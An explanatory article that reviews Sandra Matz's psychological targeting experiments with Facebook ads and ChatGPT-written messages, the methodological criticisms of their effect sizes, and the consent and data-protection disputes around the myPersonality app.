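# Criticisms of Sandra Matz's psychological targeting research and the ethics of publishing it

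## What Matz's experiments did and what she concluded

Sandra Matz is a computational social scientist who studies what people's digital traces reveal about their psychology and how messages tailored to it can change their behavior. She earned her doctorate at the University of Cambridge, joined Columbia Business School in 2017 and is now the Lulu Chow Wang Professor of Business there, according to the school's profile page *Sandra Matz*. Critics have questioned the size and cause of the effects she measured, the consent of the people whose data was used, and whether it was wise to publish a method that manipulators could copy. Much of the ethical criticism concerns her co-authors Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell rather than Matz.

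Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits from their digital traces and using those inferences to influence them. In its introduction to Matz's essay *Psychological Targeting* (2023), Columbia credits her with coining the term. Matz, Appel and Kosinski's definition in *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting* (2020) covers traces such as Facebook activity, tweets and credit card records, and attempts to change attitudes, emotions or behavior. For example, a service might infer that a customer is outgoing and recommend social activities to her.

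The traits usually come from the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which covers openness (a preference for novelty over convention), conscientiousness (being organized and careful), extraversion (seeking company and stimulation), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Each trait is a scale, and an introvert is someone who scores low on extraversion. Matz's best-known work uses Facebook Likes as the digital trace. A Like is a public mark of interest in a page or topic.

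### The 2017 Facebook experiments

When Matz arrived in Cambridge for her PhD, Kosinski and Stillwell had just published evidence that a computer could predict personality, political ideology and IQ from the pages people followed on Facebook. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave of the Wharton School and Stillwell (2017) moved from predicting traits to influencing people. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Earlier laboratory studies had found that people respond better to messages that suit their personality, but most were small, and they relied on questionnaires, which no advertiser can expect millions of people to fill in.

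Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by interest but not by personality, so Matz and her co-authors used interests to target personality traits. They began with data from myPersonality, a Facebook quiz app, active from 2007 to 2012, that had recorded its users' personality scores alongside their Likes. For each page, they averaged the trait scores of all the users in the sample who had liked it. The extraversion score of "Lady Gaga", for example, was the mean extraversion of the users who liked Lady Gaga, in standard deviations from the average.

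For the first experiment they had such averages for 65,536 Likes. They kept only Likes with at least 400 followers in the data, and only those whose followers were close to average (within 0.20 standard deviations) on the other four traits. Without that second filter, an audience picked for extraversion might also have been unusually anxious or conscientious. From the Likes that remained, they took the eight with the highest extraversion scores and the eight with the lowest among those Facebook offered to advertisers as "interests". The extraverted set, which included "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid", averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean. The introverted set, which included "Stargate" and "Computers", averaged 0.20 below it.

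They then entered each set of Likes into the interest field of Facebook's advertising tool. At the time, the tool could combine interests only with "or", so a single Like from the list was enough to place a user in the introverted or extraverted audience. The researchers never saw individual profiles, because Facebook gave them only totals for each group.

The last step was to write ads, some suited to the trait level of the audience that would see them (matched ads) and others to the opposite level (mismatched ads). If fitting a message to personality works, matched ads should produce more clicks and more conversions, which in these experiments were purchases or app installations.

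In **Study 1**, the researchers advertised a British online beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40 in the UK. Professional designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts. One ad for extraverts showed a group of women dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)". One for introverts showed a woman having a quiet moment alone at home, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Before the campaign, 38 female judges confirmed that the two sets differed in the intended way. The researchers then showed both sets to extraverted and introverted audiences for seven days.

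The campaign reached 3,129,993 women and led to 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matched ad, against about 10 in 100,000 after a mismatched one. The odds ratio was 1.54, with a confidence interval from 1.25 to 1.90. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and for events this rare it is nearly the same as the ratio of the two rates, so purchases were about 54% more frequent after matched ads. The gap was widest among introverts, who bought nearly twice as often after the introverted ad. Each sale to an introvert cost £7.80 in advertising with the matched ad and £15.93 with the mismatched one. Matching made no difference to clicks (odds ratio 1.0).

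**Study 2** repeated the design with a crossword app and the trait of openness. Low-openness Likes included "Farm Town" and "Uncle Kracker", and high-openness Likes included "Philosophy". This time the campaign used one ad for each end of the scale and ran for twelve days on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's wider ad network. It reached 84,176 people in the United States, of whom 500 installed the app. The odds ratio for matched ads was 1.38 for clicks and 1.31 for installs.

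The effect on installs came from the low-openness audience, in which 0.96% installed the app after seeing the matched ad and 0.41% after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad, but that difference was not statistically significant.

In **Study 3**, Matz and her colleagues tested whether the method could help an advertiser who already has an audience. A games company was promoting a bubble-shooting puzzle game to American women aged 35 and over who were interested in similar games, such as Farmville. The researchers looked up those games in the myPersonality data and found that their followers were more introverted than average, scoring 0.25 standard deviations below the mean for extraversion. They kept the company's picture and wrote a calmer text. The standard version opened with "Ready? FIRE!" and promised intense action; the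 new one read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The campaign reached 534,250 people, and the tailored text did better, with odds ratios of 1.30 for clicks and 1.15 for installs. With no extraverted audience for comparison, the tailored text may simply have appealed more to everyone, though the paper's supplement gives evidence that general appeal did not account for the whole difference.

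| Study | Ad | Audience | People reached | Conversions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introverted | Introverted | 762,197 | 121 | 0.016% |
| 1 | Extraverted | Introverted | 762,218 | 62 | 0.008% |
| 1 | Extraverted | Extraverted | 814,308 | 117 | 0.014% |
| 1 | Introverted | Extraverted | 791,270 | 90 | 0.011% |
| 2 | Low openness | Low openness | 18,210 | 174 | 0.96% |
| 2 | High openness | Low openness | 8,926 | 37 | 0.41% |
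| 2 | High openness | High openness | 29,277 | 140 | 0.48% |
| 2 | Low openness | High openness | 27,763 | 149 | 0.53% |
| 3 | Tailored text | Puzzle players | 209,480 | 784 | 0.37% |
| 3 | Standard text | Puzzle players | 324,770 | 1,053 | 0.32% |

The abstract summarizes these results with the figures that made the paper famous: "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases". The 40% is the click result for the crossword app in Study 2, rounded up from 1.38, and the 50% is the purchase result for the beauty retailer in Study 1, rounded down from 1.54. Two popular summaries, Cambridge Judge Business School's *How effective is psychological targeting in advertising?* (2017) and Matz's own *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations* (2018), attribute both figures to the beauty campaign, which had no effect on clicks.

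### Messages written by ChatGPT

In the 2017 experiments, software and existing data were used to find the right audience, but people had to write every ad. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used a large language model, a system that generates text in response to a prompt, to do the writing. Their paper in *Scientific Reports* describes four studies, divided into seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in all. The prompts were very short, and a typical one was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

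| Sub-study | Participants | Messages | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads for the high and low ends of four traits | Which of two opposite ads they preferred |
| 1b | 471 | The same ads, for some with a notice that AI wrote them | The same |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, exercise messages, climate appeals | The same; for climate, 100 points to divide among five appeals |
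| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads, one at a time | How persuasive each ad was; what they would pay |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches, one at a time | How persuasive each speech was; what they would donate |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one climate speech per person | How persuasive each was; what they would pay or donate |
| 4 | 297 | Ads for a weekend in Rome and for sneakers, written for each participant | How persuasive each ad was; what they would pay |

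All these outcomes are survey answers, whereas the 2017 experiments measured real clicks and purchases. The participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, so the researchers did not have to infer anyone's traits from online behavior.

Extraversion and openness gave the most consistent results. In Study 1a, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted ad, and the corresponding figure for openness was 0.36. Both effects were smaller in the larger Study 1b, at 0.29 and 0.16, but remained significant. They appeared again with the sneaker ads in Study 2 (0.19 each) and with the single ads in Study 3a (0.35 and 0.24). Conscientiousness mattered for the iPhone but had no significant effect for the sneakers.

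Agreeableness had no significant effect in any of the three tests, with estimates of −0.17, 0.00 and 0.00. Matz and her co-authors suggest that agreeable people may be easier to persuade with any message, so tailoring would add little. They also point out that none of the AI's messages mentioned altruism or harmony with others, which other research links to agreeableness. They left neuroticism out from the start, reasoning that an ad written for calm people would appeal to anxious ones too.

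Beyond the Big Five, the climate appeals that stressed loyalty, fairness or authority did better with people who shared that value, but those that stressed purity or care did not. Exercise messages that stressed either reaching goals or avoiding harm showed no significant matching effect. In Study 1b, telling participants that an AI had written the ads, or even that it had written them for particular personalities, did not measurably weaken the matching effect.

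Matching messages to personality changed people's opinions more reliably than the amount they would pay. In Study 3a, each additional standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a willingness to pay $33 more for the iPhone in the extraverted ad. Study 3c was a stricter, preregistered test in which each person saw only one version of each message. Participants again rated matched messages as more persuasive, but matching had no significant effect on how much they would pay or donate.

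Study 4 came closest to how a company might use the technique. The researchers used participants' personality scores from the earlier studies to pick the trait on which each person was furthest from average, then had ChatGPT write an ad for that trait. People who first saw a personalized ad were willing to spend $117 more on the weekend in Rome than those who first saw a generic one. The difference for the sneakers was not significant. Across the paper, 30 of the 33 effects tested pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

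These early results came from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Study 1 used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, the month before the paper came out. The later studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports in its literature review that research with later models has had mixed results on how much personalization adds to a good generic message.

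### What the authors concluded

In 2017, Matz and her co-authors concluded from the Facebook experiments that tailoring appeals to the psychology of large groups "allowed us to influence their actual behaviors and choices". They called their figures a conservative estimate because they had used only one Like per person, while an advertiser with someone's full online history could build a far more accurate profile. They expected the method to become more effective once advertisers could also infer people's moods from their speech or phone sensors.

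Matz and her colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only two traits, and only audiences picked from the ends of the scale. They also noted that the link between a Like and a trait can fade. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have marked out introverts when the series began in 2011 and lost that meaning as its audience grew. Anyone using the method would have to keep updating it.

In public they put the conclusion more bluntly. Cambridge Judge Business School wrote in a summary published in the week after the paper appeared that "psychological targeting works", and Matz wrote two months later that psychological mass persuasion "isn't science fiction". In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Kosinski called such targeting "not only possible but effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion".

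In their 2024 paper, Matz and colleagues also argued that if one algorithm can infer a person's traits and another can write the message, a company could automate the whole process and run it for almost nothing once it had built the system. They again called their estimates conservative, this time because their prompts were so brief, but they left open whether ChatGPT's messages would beat a professional copywriter's. In her 2023 essay, Matz looks well beyond advertising and argues that understanding someone's needs and motivations gives you power over that person's opinions, emotions and behavior. She thinks that power could help people save money or get early help for depression as readily as it could exploit them.

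## Whether the effects are real and large enough to matter

The 2017 experiments compared people who saw matched ads with people who saw mismatched ones. This isolates the effect of matching only if the two groups were alike in every other way that affects buying. In a 2018 letter to PNAS, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, the advertising researchers Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued that nothing guaranteed this. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that its treatment caused the result. Matz and her co-authors chose the audiences and the ads, but they did not randomly assign users to ads. Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw which ad, and it optimized those choices.

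### How ad delivery can imitate persuasion

Johnson later named this problem divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, trace it to the auction that determines which ad a user sees. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on relevance, which includes the platform's estimate of how that user will respond to each ad. Two ads aimed at the same audience therefore reach different kinds of people.

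Their example is a landscaper who tests an ad about the beauty of native gardens against one about saving water. Invented figures show how the test can mislead. Suppose nature lovers hire the landscaper at a rate of 3 in 1,000 whichever ad they see, and craft enthusiasts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the platform shows the water ad to 8,000 nature lovers and 2,000 craft enthusiasts, 26 people hire the landscaper. If it shows the beauty ad to 2,000 nature lovers and 8,000 craft enthusiasts, 14 do. The water ad looks almost twice as effective, although the choice of ad didn't affect whether anyone hired the landscaper.

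The landscaper cannot detect this, because the platform reports only totals, at best broken down by coarse groups such as age and gender. The platforms' own testing tools don't remove the problem either. They randomly assign people to be eligible for one ad or the other, but the delivery algorithm then picks a different mix of people from each group. Braun and Schwartz show that the error can change the size of an estimated difference and even reverse its direction, so it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

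Eckles, Gordon and Johnson calculated that a bias of 25% in Study 1 (the beauty retailer), 9% in Study 2 (the crossword app) and 5% in Study 3 (the puzzle game) would be enough to explain the 2017 conversion results. These figures match the lower ends of the confidence intervals that Matz and colleagues reported (1.25, 1.09 and 1.05), so a bias of that size would leave a result that chance could explain. The bias would have to reach 54%, 31% and 15% to erase the central estimates altogether.

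The critics cited a comparable Facebook study, with a documented bias of 6% and an interval from 2% to 11%, to show how large a bias is realistic. A bias of that size could explain the effect in Study 3, and Study 2 is borderline. Explaining the effect in Study 1 would take a bias about four times as large as the documented one, so its result is the most robust of the three. However, one benchmark from another campaign cannot establish how large the bias was in Matz's studies.

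### What the reply answers and what it leaves open

Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell replied in PNAS that Facebook's optimization was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. They said the groups who saw the different ads differed little in age and gender. The effect had also held in the original analysis after adjusting for age in Study 1, and for age and gender in Study 2. They added that a single confound was unlikely to produce the same interaction across the studies.

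The argument from the interaction is stronger, and it depends on the design of Studies 1 and 2, which showed each set of ads to both audiences. If Facebook had simply found better customers for the introverted beauty ads, those ads would have sold more to both introverts (matched) and extraverts (mismatched), and the advantage would have canceled out.

The regression measures how much the relative performance of the two sets of ads differed between audiences. Among introverts, the introverted ads sold 1.95 times as well as the extraverted ones; among extraverts, they sold 0.79 times as well. Dividing 1.95 by 0.79 gives about 2.5, which is the interaction effect in the paper (a coefficient of 0.90 on a logarithmic scale). An overall advantage for either set of ads would not change this ratio. A bias could inflate it only by helping the introverted ads more among introverts than among extraverts.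 To explain Study 2 as well, a similar bias would have to affect the crossword app ads, which were targeted by openness.

Divergent delivery could bias an ad's results differently in each audience, because relevance depends on both the ad and the user. Within the introverted audience, the software might have shown the quiet ads to women who were keen buyers of cosmetics and the party ads to women who enjoy lively pictures but seldom buy. There is no evidence that this happened, but Facebook's summary figures could not have revealed it.

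Similar ages and genders are only limited evidence that the groups were comparable, because a platform sorts users by much finer information. In a 2024 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang found that Facebook's algorithms shaped substantial differences in reach and click rates between treatment and control groups, even after controlling for the available demographics. Study 3 is the most vulnerable to this problem, because the argument from the interaction does not apply to a study with only one audience.

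An advertiser may not care whether a matched ad persuades people or merely helps Facebook find likely buyers, since the sales are the same. But Matz and her co-authors claimed to have changed people's behavior, which requires that the ads persuaded people. They ran their ads on a live platform, which made the test more realistic but meant giving up control over who saw which ad. A stronger test would randomize which individuals see each ad and then count their purchases. No one appears to have published a randomized replication of the 2017 ads.

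### Clicks, purchases and the quality of the ads

Later in 2018, Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman published another critical letter in PNAS. They objected that response rates were low, that some mismatched ads drew more clicks than matched ones, and that nobody had tested the quality of the ads beforehand. Before the campaign, judges had rated how extraverted or open-minded the ads seemed, but not how good they were.

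Sharp works at the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research center at the University of South Australia. The institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* makes the case to marketers. It points out that click rates in Study 1 were below the industry average for Facebook ads, and that the highest rate came from introverts who saw ads designed for extraverts. That is correct, but the margin was tiny. About 0.36% of introverts clicked on the extraverted ads and 0.35% on the introverted ones, a gap that chance could easily produce.

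The click counts, however, make the purchase result harder to interpret. Matched ads drew 5,210 clicks and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ads drew 5,136 clicks and led to 152. If the buyers arrived by clicking, 4.6% of clickers bought something after a matched ad and 3.0% after a mismatched one, so almost all of the difference arose after the click. Matched ads may have attracted women who were better suited to the product, or put them in a better frame of mind to buy. But the same result could appear if the delivery algorithm had shown the matched ads to keener shoppers.

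Study 2 showed the opposite pattern. Matched ads drew more clicks, but 43% of the people who clicked on them installed the app, compared with 46% for mismatched ads. Matched ads led to more conversions in both studies, but matching helped at a different stage in each, which weakens the argument that the studies repeat the same effect.

Matz and her co-authors replied to the complaint about ad quality that their analysis had controlled for each ad's overall appeal. This is a good answer for Studies 1 and 2, because a better ad should sell more to both audiences, and the interaction between ad and audience excludes that general advantage. It does not help with Study 3.

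Both groups of critics disclosed ties to Facebook, where Eckles had once worked. Facebook had competing interests, since it sold advertising on the strength of its targeting but in 2018 also faced accusations that its data had helped political manipulators. Stillwell disclosed that he had earned revenue from myPersonality until 2012, unrelated to these studies, and none of the four authors took payment for the campaigns. Regardless of these interests, readers can check the main objections against the design and the published counts.

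### How much difference the ads made

Even if matching caused the whole gap, the gap was small in absolute terms. In Study 1, 238 of the 1,576,505 people shown matched ads bought something, against 152 of the 1,553,488 shown mismatched ones. That is about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Allowing for sampling error alone, the figure could be anywhere from roughly one in 13,000 to one in 35,000. The app campaigns had lower odds ratios but larger absolute effects, because installing an app is much more common than buying from an online shop.

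| Study | Conversion | Rate with tailored ad | Rate with comparison ad | People reached per extra conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchase | 0.0151% | 0.0098% | About 19,000 |
| 2 | App installation | 0.66% | 0.51% | About 650 |
| 3 | App installation | 0.37% | 0.32% | About 2,000 |

"Up to 50% more purchases" and "one more purchase per 19,000 people" describe the same result. The percentage is more useful to an advertiser, who wants to know what the whole campaign returns. Costs in Study 1 work out at about £1,920 each for the matched and mismatched ads, so matching brought 86 more sales for about the same money. The return on investment was about 410% for both kinds of matched ad, compared with 300% and 219% for the mismatched ones. The absolute figure is more useful for assessing the fear that such ads control people, since more than 99.98% of the women who saw a matched ad bought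 nothing.

Matz had defended small effects before the advertising paper came out, in a dispute about money and happiness. She, Joe Gladstone and Stillwell had linked people's bank spending to their personality and reported that people were more satisfied with life when their purchases suited them. Christopher Boyce and three colleagues criticized the analysis, partly because the effects were so small. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell replied in *In a World of Big Data, Small Effects Can Still Matter* (2017) that the critics had misunderstood their aim, which was to study patterns of spending rather than its volume. They also ran a simulation to show that a statistical artifact the critics had proposed did not drive the results. They argued more broadly that small effects can be valuable if they are reliable.

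The argument from scale multiplies a small effect by a large audience. A campaign that reached 100 million people with the same effect as in Study 1 would produce about 5,300 additional purchases. A shop would welcome those sales, and a few thousand votes can decide a close election. But votes may not be as easy to influence as cosmetics purchases, and the argument works only if the effect is reliable. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so if Facebook's delivery skewed the comparison, showing the ads to ten times as many people would not have corrected it. Small effects are the most vulnerable to this problem because even a small bias can produce a difference of the same size.

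Studies 1 and 2 may also overstate the benefit of tailoring because neither included a neutral ad. Some of the gap between matched and mismatched ads may reflect the harm done by an unsuitable message, which an ordinary advertiser would not send on purpose. Only Study 3 used an advertiser's standard text as the comparison, and it produced the smallest odds ratio for conversions, 1.15.

### Whether tailoring adds anything when AI writes the message

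Later experiments with language models have made the missing comparison between a tailored message and a competent generic one. There is much stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it persuades them better when it has information about them.

In an early test published in PNAS in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts asked 8,587 people for personal details and put these into prompts for GPT-4, a model now several generations old, which wrote each person a political message on the spot. Other participants read a message written without such details. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages shifted stated attitudes by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20. The difference favored the generic messages but was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). Changing the type and number of details in the prompt made no material difference.

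Matz and Jacob Teeny, who had worked with her on the ChatGPT experiments, responded in a letter to PNAS titled *We need to understand "when" not "if" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. That position fits their own results, which varied from trait to trait, and is more modest than the claim that psychological targeting works. But a theory of "when" has to predict in advance which traits and topics targeting will work for, or no failed result can count against it. Hackenburg and Margetts answered with a letter on how to measure personalized persuasion robustly.

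In 2025, Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in PNAS with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two preregistered survey experiments, they used AI to argue against people's existing views. Participants read a generic message, read one customized to their traits and beliefs, or interacted with the AI. Every version changed attitudes compared with the control group and shifted stated support for candidates who held the views in question. Neither customization nor interaction did much better than a single generic message.

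The best-known evidence that personalization makes messages more persuasive is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them (confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant.

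This is encouraging for Matz's view, but the 81% comes from comparing a personalized AI with a human, so it reflects both the model's skill and the benefit of personal information. A significant result for one version and a non-significant result for another do not prove that the versions differ. The personal information was demographic and political, and the experiment did not test personality matching.

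*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a much larger study that Hackenburg and a larger team published in *Science* in 2025, estimated the benefit of personalization. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in total. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompting strategy made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization added less than one percentage point of attitude change on average, which the samples were large enough to detect but which was small compared with the gains from training and prompting.

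These experiments mostly personalized by demographics, politics or stated opinions, so they bear only indirectly on targeting by the Big Five. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), which concerns British political ads matched to people's openness, offers some independent support for such targeting. It too measured how persuasive the ads were, not what people did afterwards.

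The outcomes in the language-model experiments were ratings, stated attitudes or intentions, as in Matz's own ChatGPT studies. The 2017 experiments counted real purchases and installations, but the researchers did not control who saw the ads.

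## Whether the people studied gave consent

The 2017 experiments relied on myPersonality users, whose test scores and profiles showed which Likes went with which traits. These users agreed to take part in research, and the dispute is over how much they understood and how well the researchers protected their data. The roughly 3.7 million people who later saw the ads were not asked for consent.

### What myPersonality users agreed to

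David Stillwell created myPersonality in June 2007, between finishing his psychology degree and starting a doctorate at Nottingham. He meant to share a personality questionnaire with his Facebook friends, but it spread, and about six million people took one of the app's tests before it closed in 2012. Michal Kosinski joined him in 2009. According to her 2023 essay, Matz met the two men in 2011, and she joined them at Cambridge for her doctorate after the app had closed.

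People took the tests mainly to see their scores, which the app showed immediately, and they could do so without sharing their profile data. According to Stillwell and Kosinski's *myPersonality Project website* (2015), users who wanted to donate that data had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a Facebook pop-up. The website reports that about 40% of users did so. Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015), in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences*, put the share at about 30%, or more than two million people.

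Two separate steps are more than many apps asked for. But the 2015 paper, a guide for researchers who wanted to use Facebook, also warned that internet users had learned to click "Agree" without reading the fine print. It recommended using short, plain consent forms and letting participants review and retract anything collected about them. Stillwell told the technology site Gizmodo in March 2018 that past myPersonality users could delete their data only until 2017, when he fully disabled the app. He added that researchers do not normally delete anonymized data on request.

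Gizmodo also objected that users had given their data for academic research, while the 2017 experiments used it to sell cosmetics. Stillwell replied that the university's Psychometrics Centre, where he worked, made no profit from the experiments and fully controlled the ads and the design. The study had an academic purpose, and it used average scores for each Like, so no user's record went to the retailer. Still, someone who took a personality quiz in 2009 could hardly have expected their answers to help a cosmetics retailer find customers.

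The project's page listed other commercial uses of the database, including personalizing apps for the Hilton hotel chain and promoting a video game. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose. Both statements could be true if the companies received predictions built from the database but not the records themselves.

### Who received the data, and how anonymous it was

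Stillwell and Kosinski shared records with other scholars for non-commercial research. By 2015 nearly 200 researchers had used them. In May 2018 New Scientist counted about 280 registered collaborators at nearly 150 institutions, according to Cambridge's student newspaper, Varsity. ITPro's *4 million Facebook users' details 'exposed by Cambridge academics'* reported that the collaborators included researchers from Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Company researchers could use the data for non-commercial purposes if they accepted strict data protection terms.

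Before sharing the records, the researchers removed names and Facebook IDs and gave each person a new ID number, which still linked the rest of that person's data. The database held Big Five scores for 3.1 million users; the age, gender, location and relationship status of 4.3 million; and 22 million status updates from 150,000. These totals are hard to reconcile with an opt-in rate of 40%, which would give 2.4 million donated profiles. Some details may have come from the tests rather than from profiles, but none of the published accounts explains the gap.

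Removing a name protects little when the rest of the record is distinctive. Someone who remembered the exact wording of a colleague's post could search for that sentence and find the colleague's ID number, along with any test scores filed under it. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, told New Scientist that the anonymization was easy to reverse, and an automated process might have identified users in large numbers. The risk must have been greatest for the 150,000 people whose status updates were in the database, and much lower for someone described only by age, gender and a large city. No one appears to have reported a case of an outsider identifying a user.

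### The suspension, the leak and the ban

In March 2018, newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook then began reviewing other apps that had gathered large amounts of information. On 7 April it suspended myPersonality over concerns that the app's wording about data sharing broke Facebook's terms.

The same month, Stillwell and Kosinski learned that an American professor with access to the data had put the login details in a public file for students on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. New Scientist broke the story in May, reporting that the details had been there for about four years and that anyone could find them with a simple web search. Stillwell and Kosinski said that the professor had breached the terms of access, that they closed the account once they knew, and that nothing else like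 it had happened in nine years of collaboration. They had stopped sharing the data in April because, they said, running the project was a burden for just the two of them.

The safety of the whole database depended on the least careful of its almost 300 account holders. Only one was careless in nine years, but the project took about four years to notice the mistake.

Facebook banned the app on 22 August. Writing for the company in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) said it did so because the app's creators had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would tell roughly four million people that their information might have been misused. It did not plan to notify their friends, because it had no evidence that the app had collected friends' data.

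Stillwell disputed nearly all of this. In a statement to Fortune (Fleishman, 2018, *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues as Cambridge Analytica Fallout Continues*), he said that users had "explicitly and repeatedly" given every necessary consent. He called the ban "nonsensical and purely for PR reasons", because nobody had used the app since 2012, and said that Facebook had never told him which of its terms he had broken. The BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app* (2018) reports his claim that the app had been "certified" as compliant soon after its launch. He also pointed out that Facebook had long known about the research and had invited him to a workshop on academic uses of its data in 2011.

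Facebook and Stillwell contradict each other about the audit. Stillwell told Varsity that he was willing to give Facebook any information it was entitled to under its terms, which leaves open whether he thought those terms entitled it to an audit. He declined to tell Fortune whether he had refused one.

Stillwell's point about Facebook's motives is plausible, because the company was under heavy pressure to look strict and a ban could not recall data that hundreds of researchers already had. But his defense of consent did not answer the main charge. Facebook accepted in its announcement that people had chosen to share their information with the app, but objected to what happened to the information afterwards. Fleishman noted that Stillwell's statement did not address how well the data was secured.

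### What the regulator concluded

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was already investigating political uses of personal data when it received a report of the myPersonality breach. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (November 2018) described the ICO's inquiry into the app as "ongoing". The ICO was still working out how the researchers had anonymized the dataset and how likely a full re-identification was, which it needed to know to judge the possible harm.

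The ICO finished an audit of the Psychometrics Centre and the university's handling of information, and made 42 recommendations. Among other problems, it found that the university had no overall policy on who could access data, and that it was hard to tell who had seen the personal data used in projects. It considered no enforcement action against Cambridge because it decided the university was not a relevant "data controller", the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. This matches the university's position that myPersonality was Stillwell's private venture, which he started before he joined Cambridge and ran on private servers.

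In its final letter to Parliament on the investigation, the ICO (2020) said it would soon publish a report on the Psychometrics Centre audit. The letter does not mention myPersonality, and no published ICO finding on whether the app broke the law can be traced.

### How Kogan's app differed

Journalists often confused myPersonality with thisisyourdigitallife, the app that supplied Cambridge Analytica. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, built that app separately. About 300,000 people used it, but it also collected data about their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Facebook estimated that it gathered information on up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell the data, or models based on it, to SCL Elections, the company behind Cambridge Analytica.

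The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre says in its *Statement on politics* that no app it developed ever took profile information from users' friends, and that Kogan was never part of the Centre and never acted for it. If myPersonality was a private venture, the first assurance doesn't strictly cover it, but Stillwell said that myPersonality never took friends' information either, and Facebook found no evidence against him.

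Kogan and his students had access to myPersonality data for academic work in 2013 and 2014. He was asked to delete it in 2014, and he assured the university that he had done so and had never used it for SCL. Stillwell and Kosinski say that they turned Kogan down when he asked to use their data for SCL that year. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, Kogan agreed that Stillwell withheld the data because he had promised users it was for academic research. But Kogan said that Stillwell and Kosinski still planned to help SCL with personality predictions until a disagreement about money. None of these accounts mentions Matz taking part in the talks.

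The University of Cambridge (2018) says that in 2015 it rejected Kogan's application for ethical approval to use his company's Facebook data in academic research. A member of its ethics committee explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Don’t blame Cambridge for Facebook’s privacy crisis* that the app's users had consented but their friends, the source of most of the data, had not. Facebook's approach to consent "falls far below the ethical expectations of the university", according to committee correspondence quoted in Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament*.

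### The people who saw the ads

Matz bears more responsibility for the ad experiments than for myPersonality. She and Kosinski had the idea, she designed the studies with Kosinski and Stillwell, and she analyzed the data.

Matz and colleagues report that the ethics committee of Cambridge's psychology department approved the research. They say the targeting was completely anonymous at the individual level because Facebook gave them only totals for each audience, and that this made it "impossible to identify, interact with and obtain consent from individual participants".

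Anonymity resolves most of the privacy objection. But the paper warns that anyone who follows a link aimed at introverts reveals to the advertiser that they are probably introverted. A customer who then places an order also gives a name and address, so a shop that recorded which ad she clicked could link the trait to her name. There is no sign that the beauty retailer did this.

Consent also lets people refuse to be experimented on. Someone who secretly changed the music in a railway station to see whether travelers spent more would be experimenting on them, even without knowing their names. In 2014 many people were angry to learn that Facebook had secretly experimented on its users. According to The Psychologist, the company showed some users fewer positive or negative stories in their News Feeds for a week to see whether their emotions changed. Two years before the ad experiments were published,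 Kosinski and colleagues cited the public reaction as a warning to online researchers.

The refusal of Kogan's application helps distinguish a loss of privacy from an attempt to change behavior. The friends of his app's users lost some privacy, but his research did not try to influence them. The beauty ads were an experiment in persuading the women who saw them, though these women kept most of their privacy.

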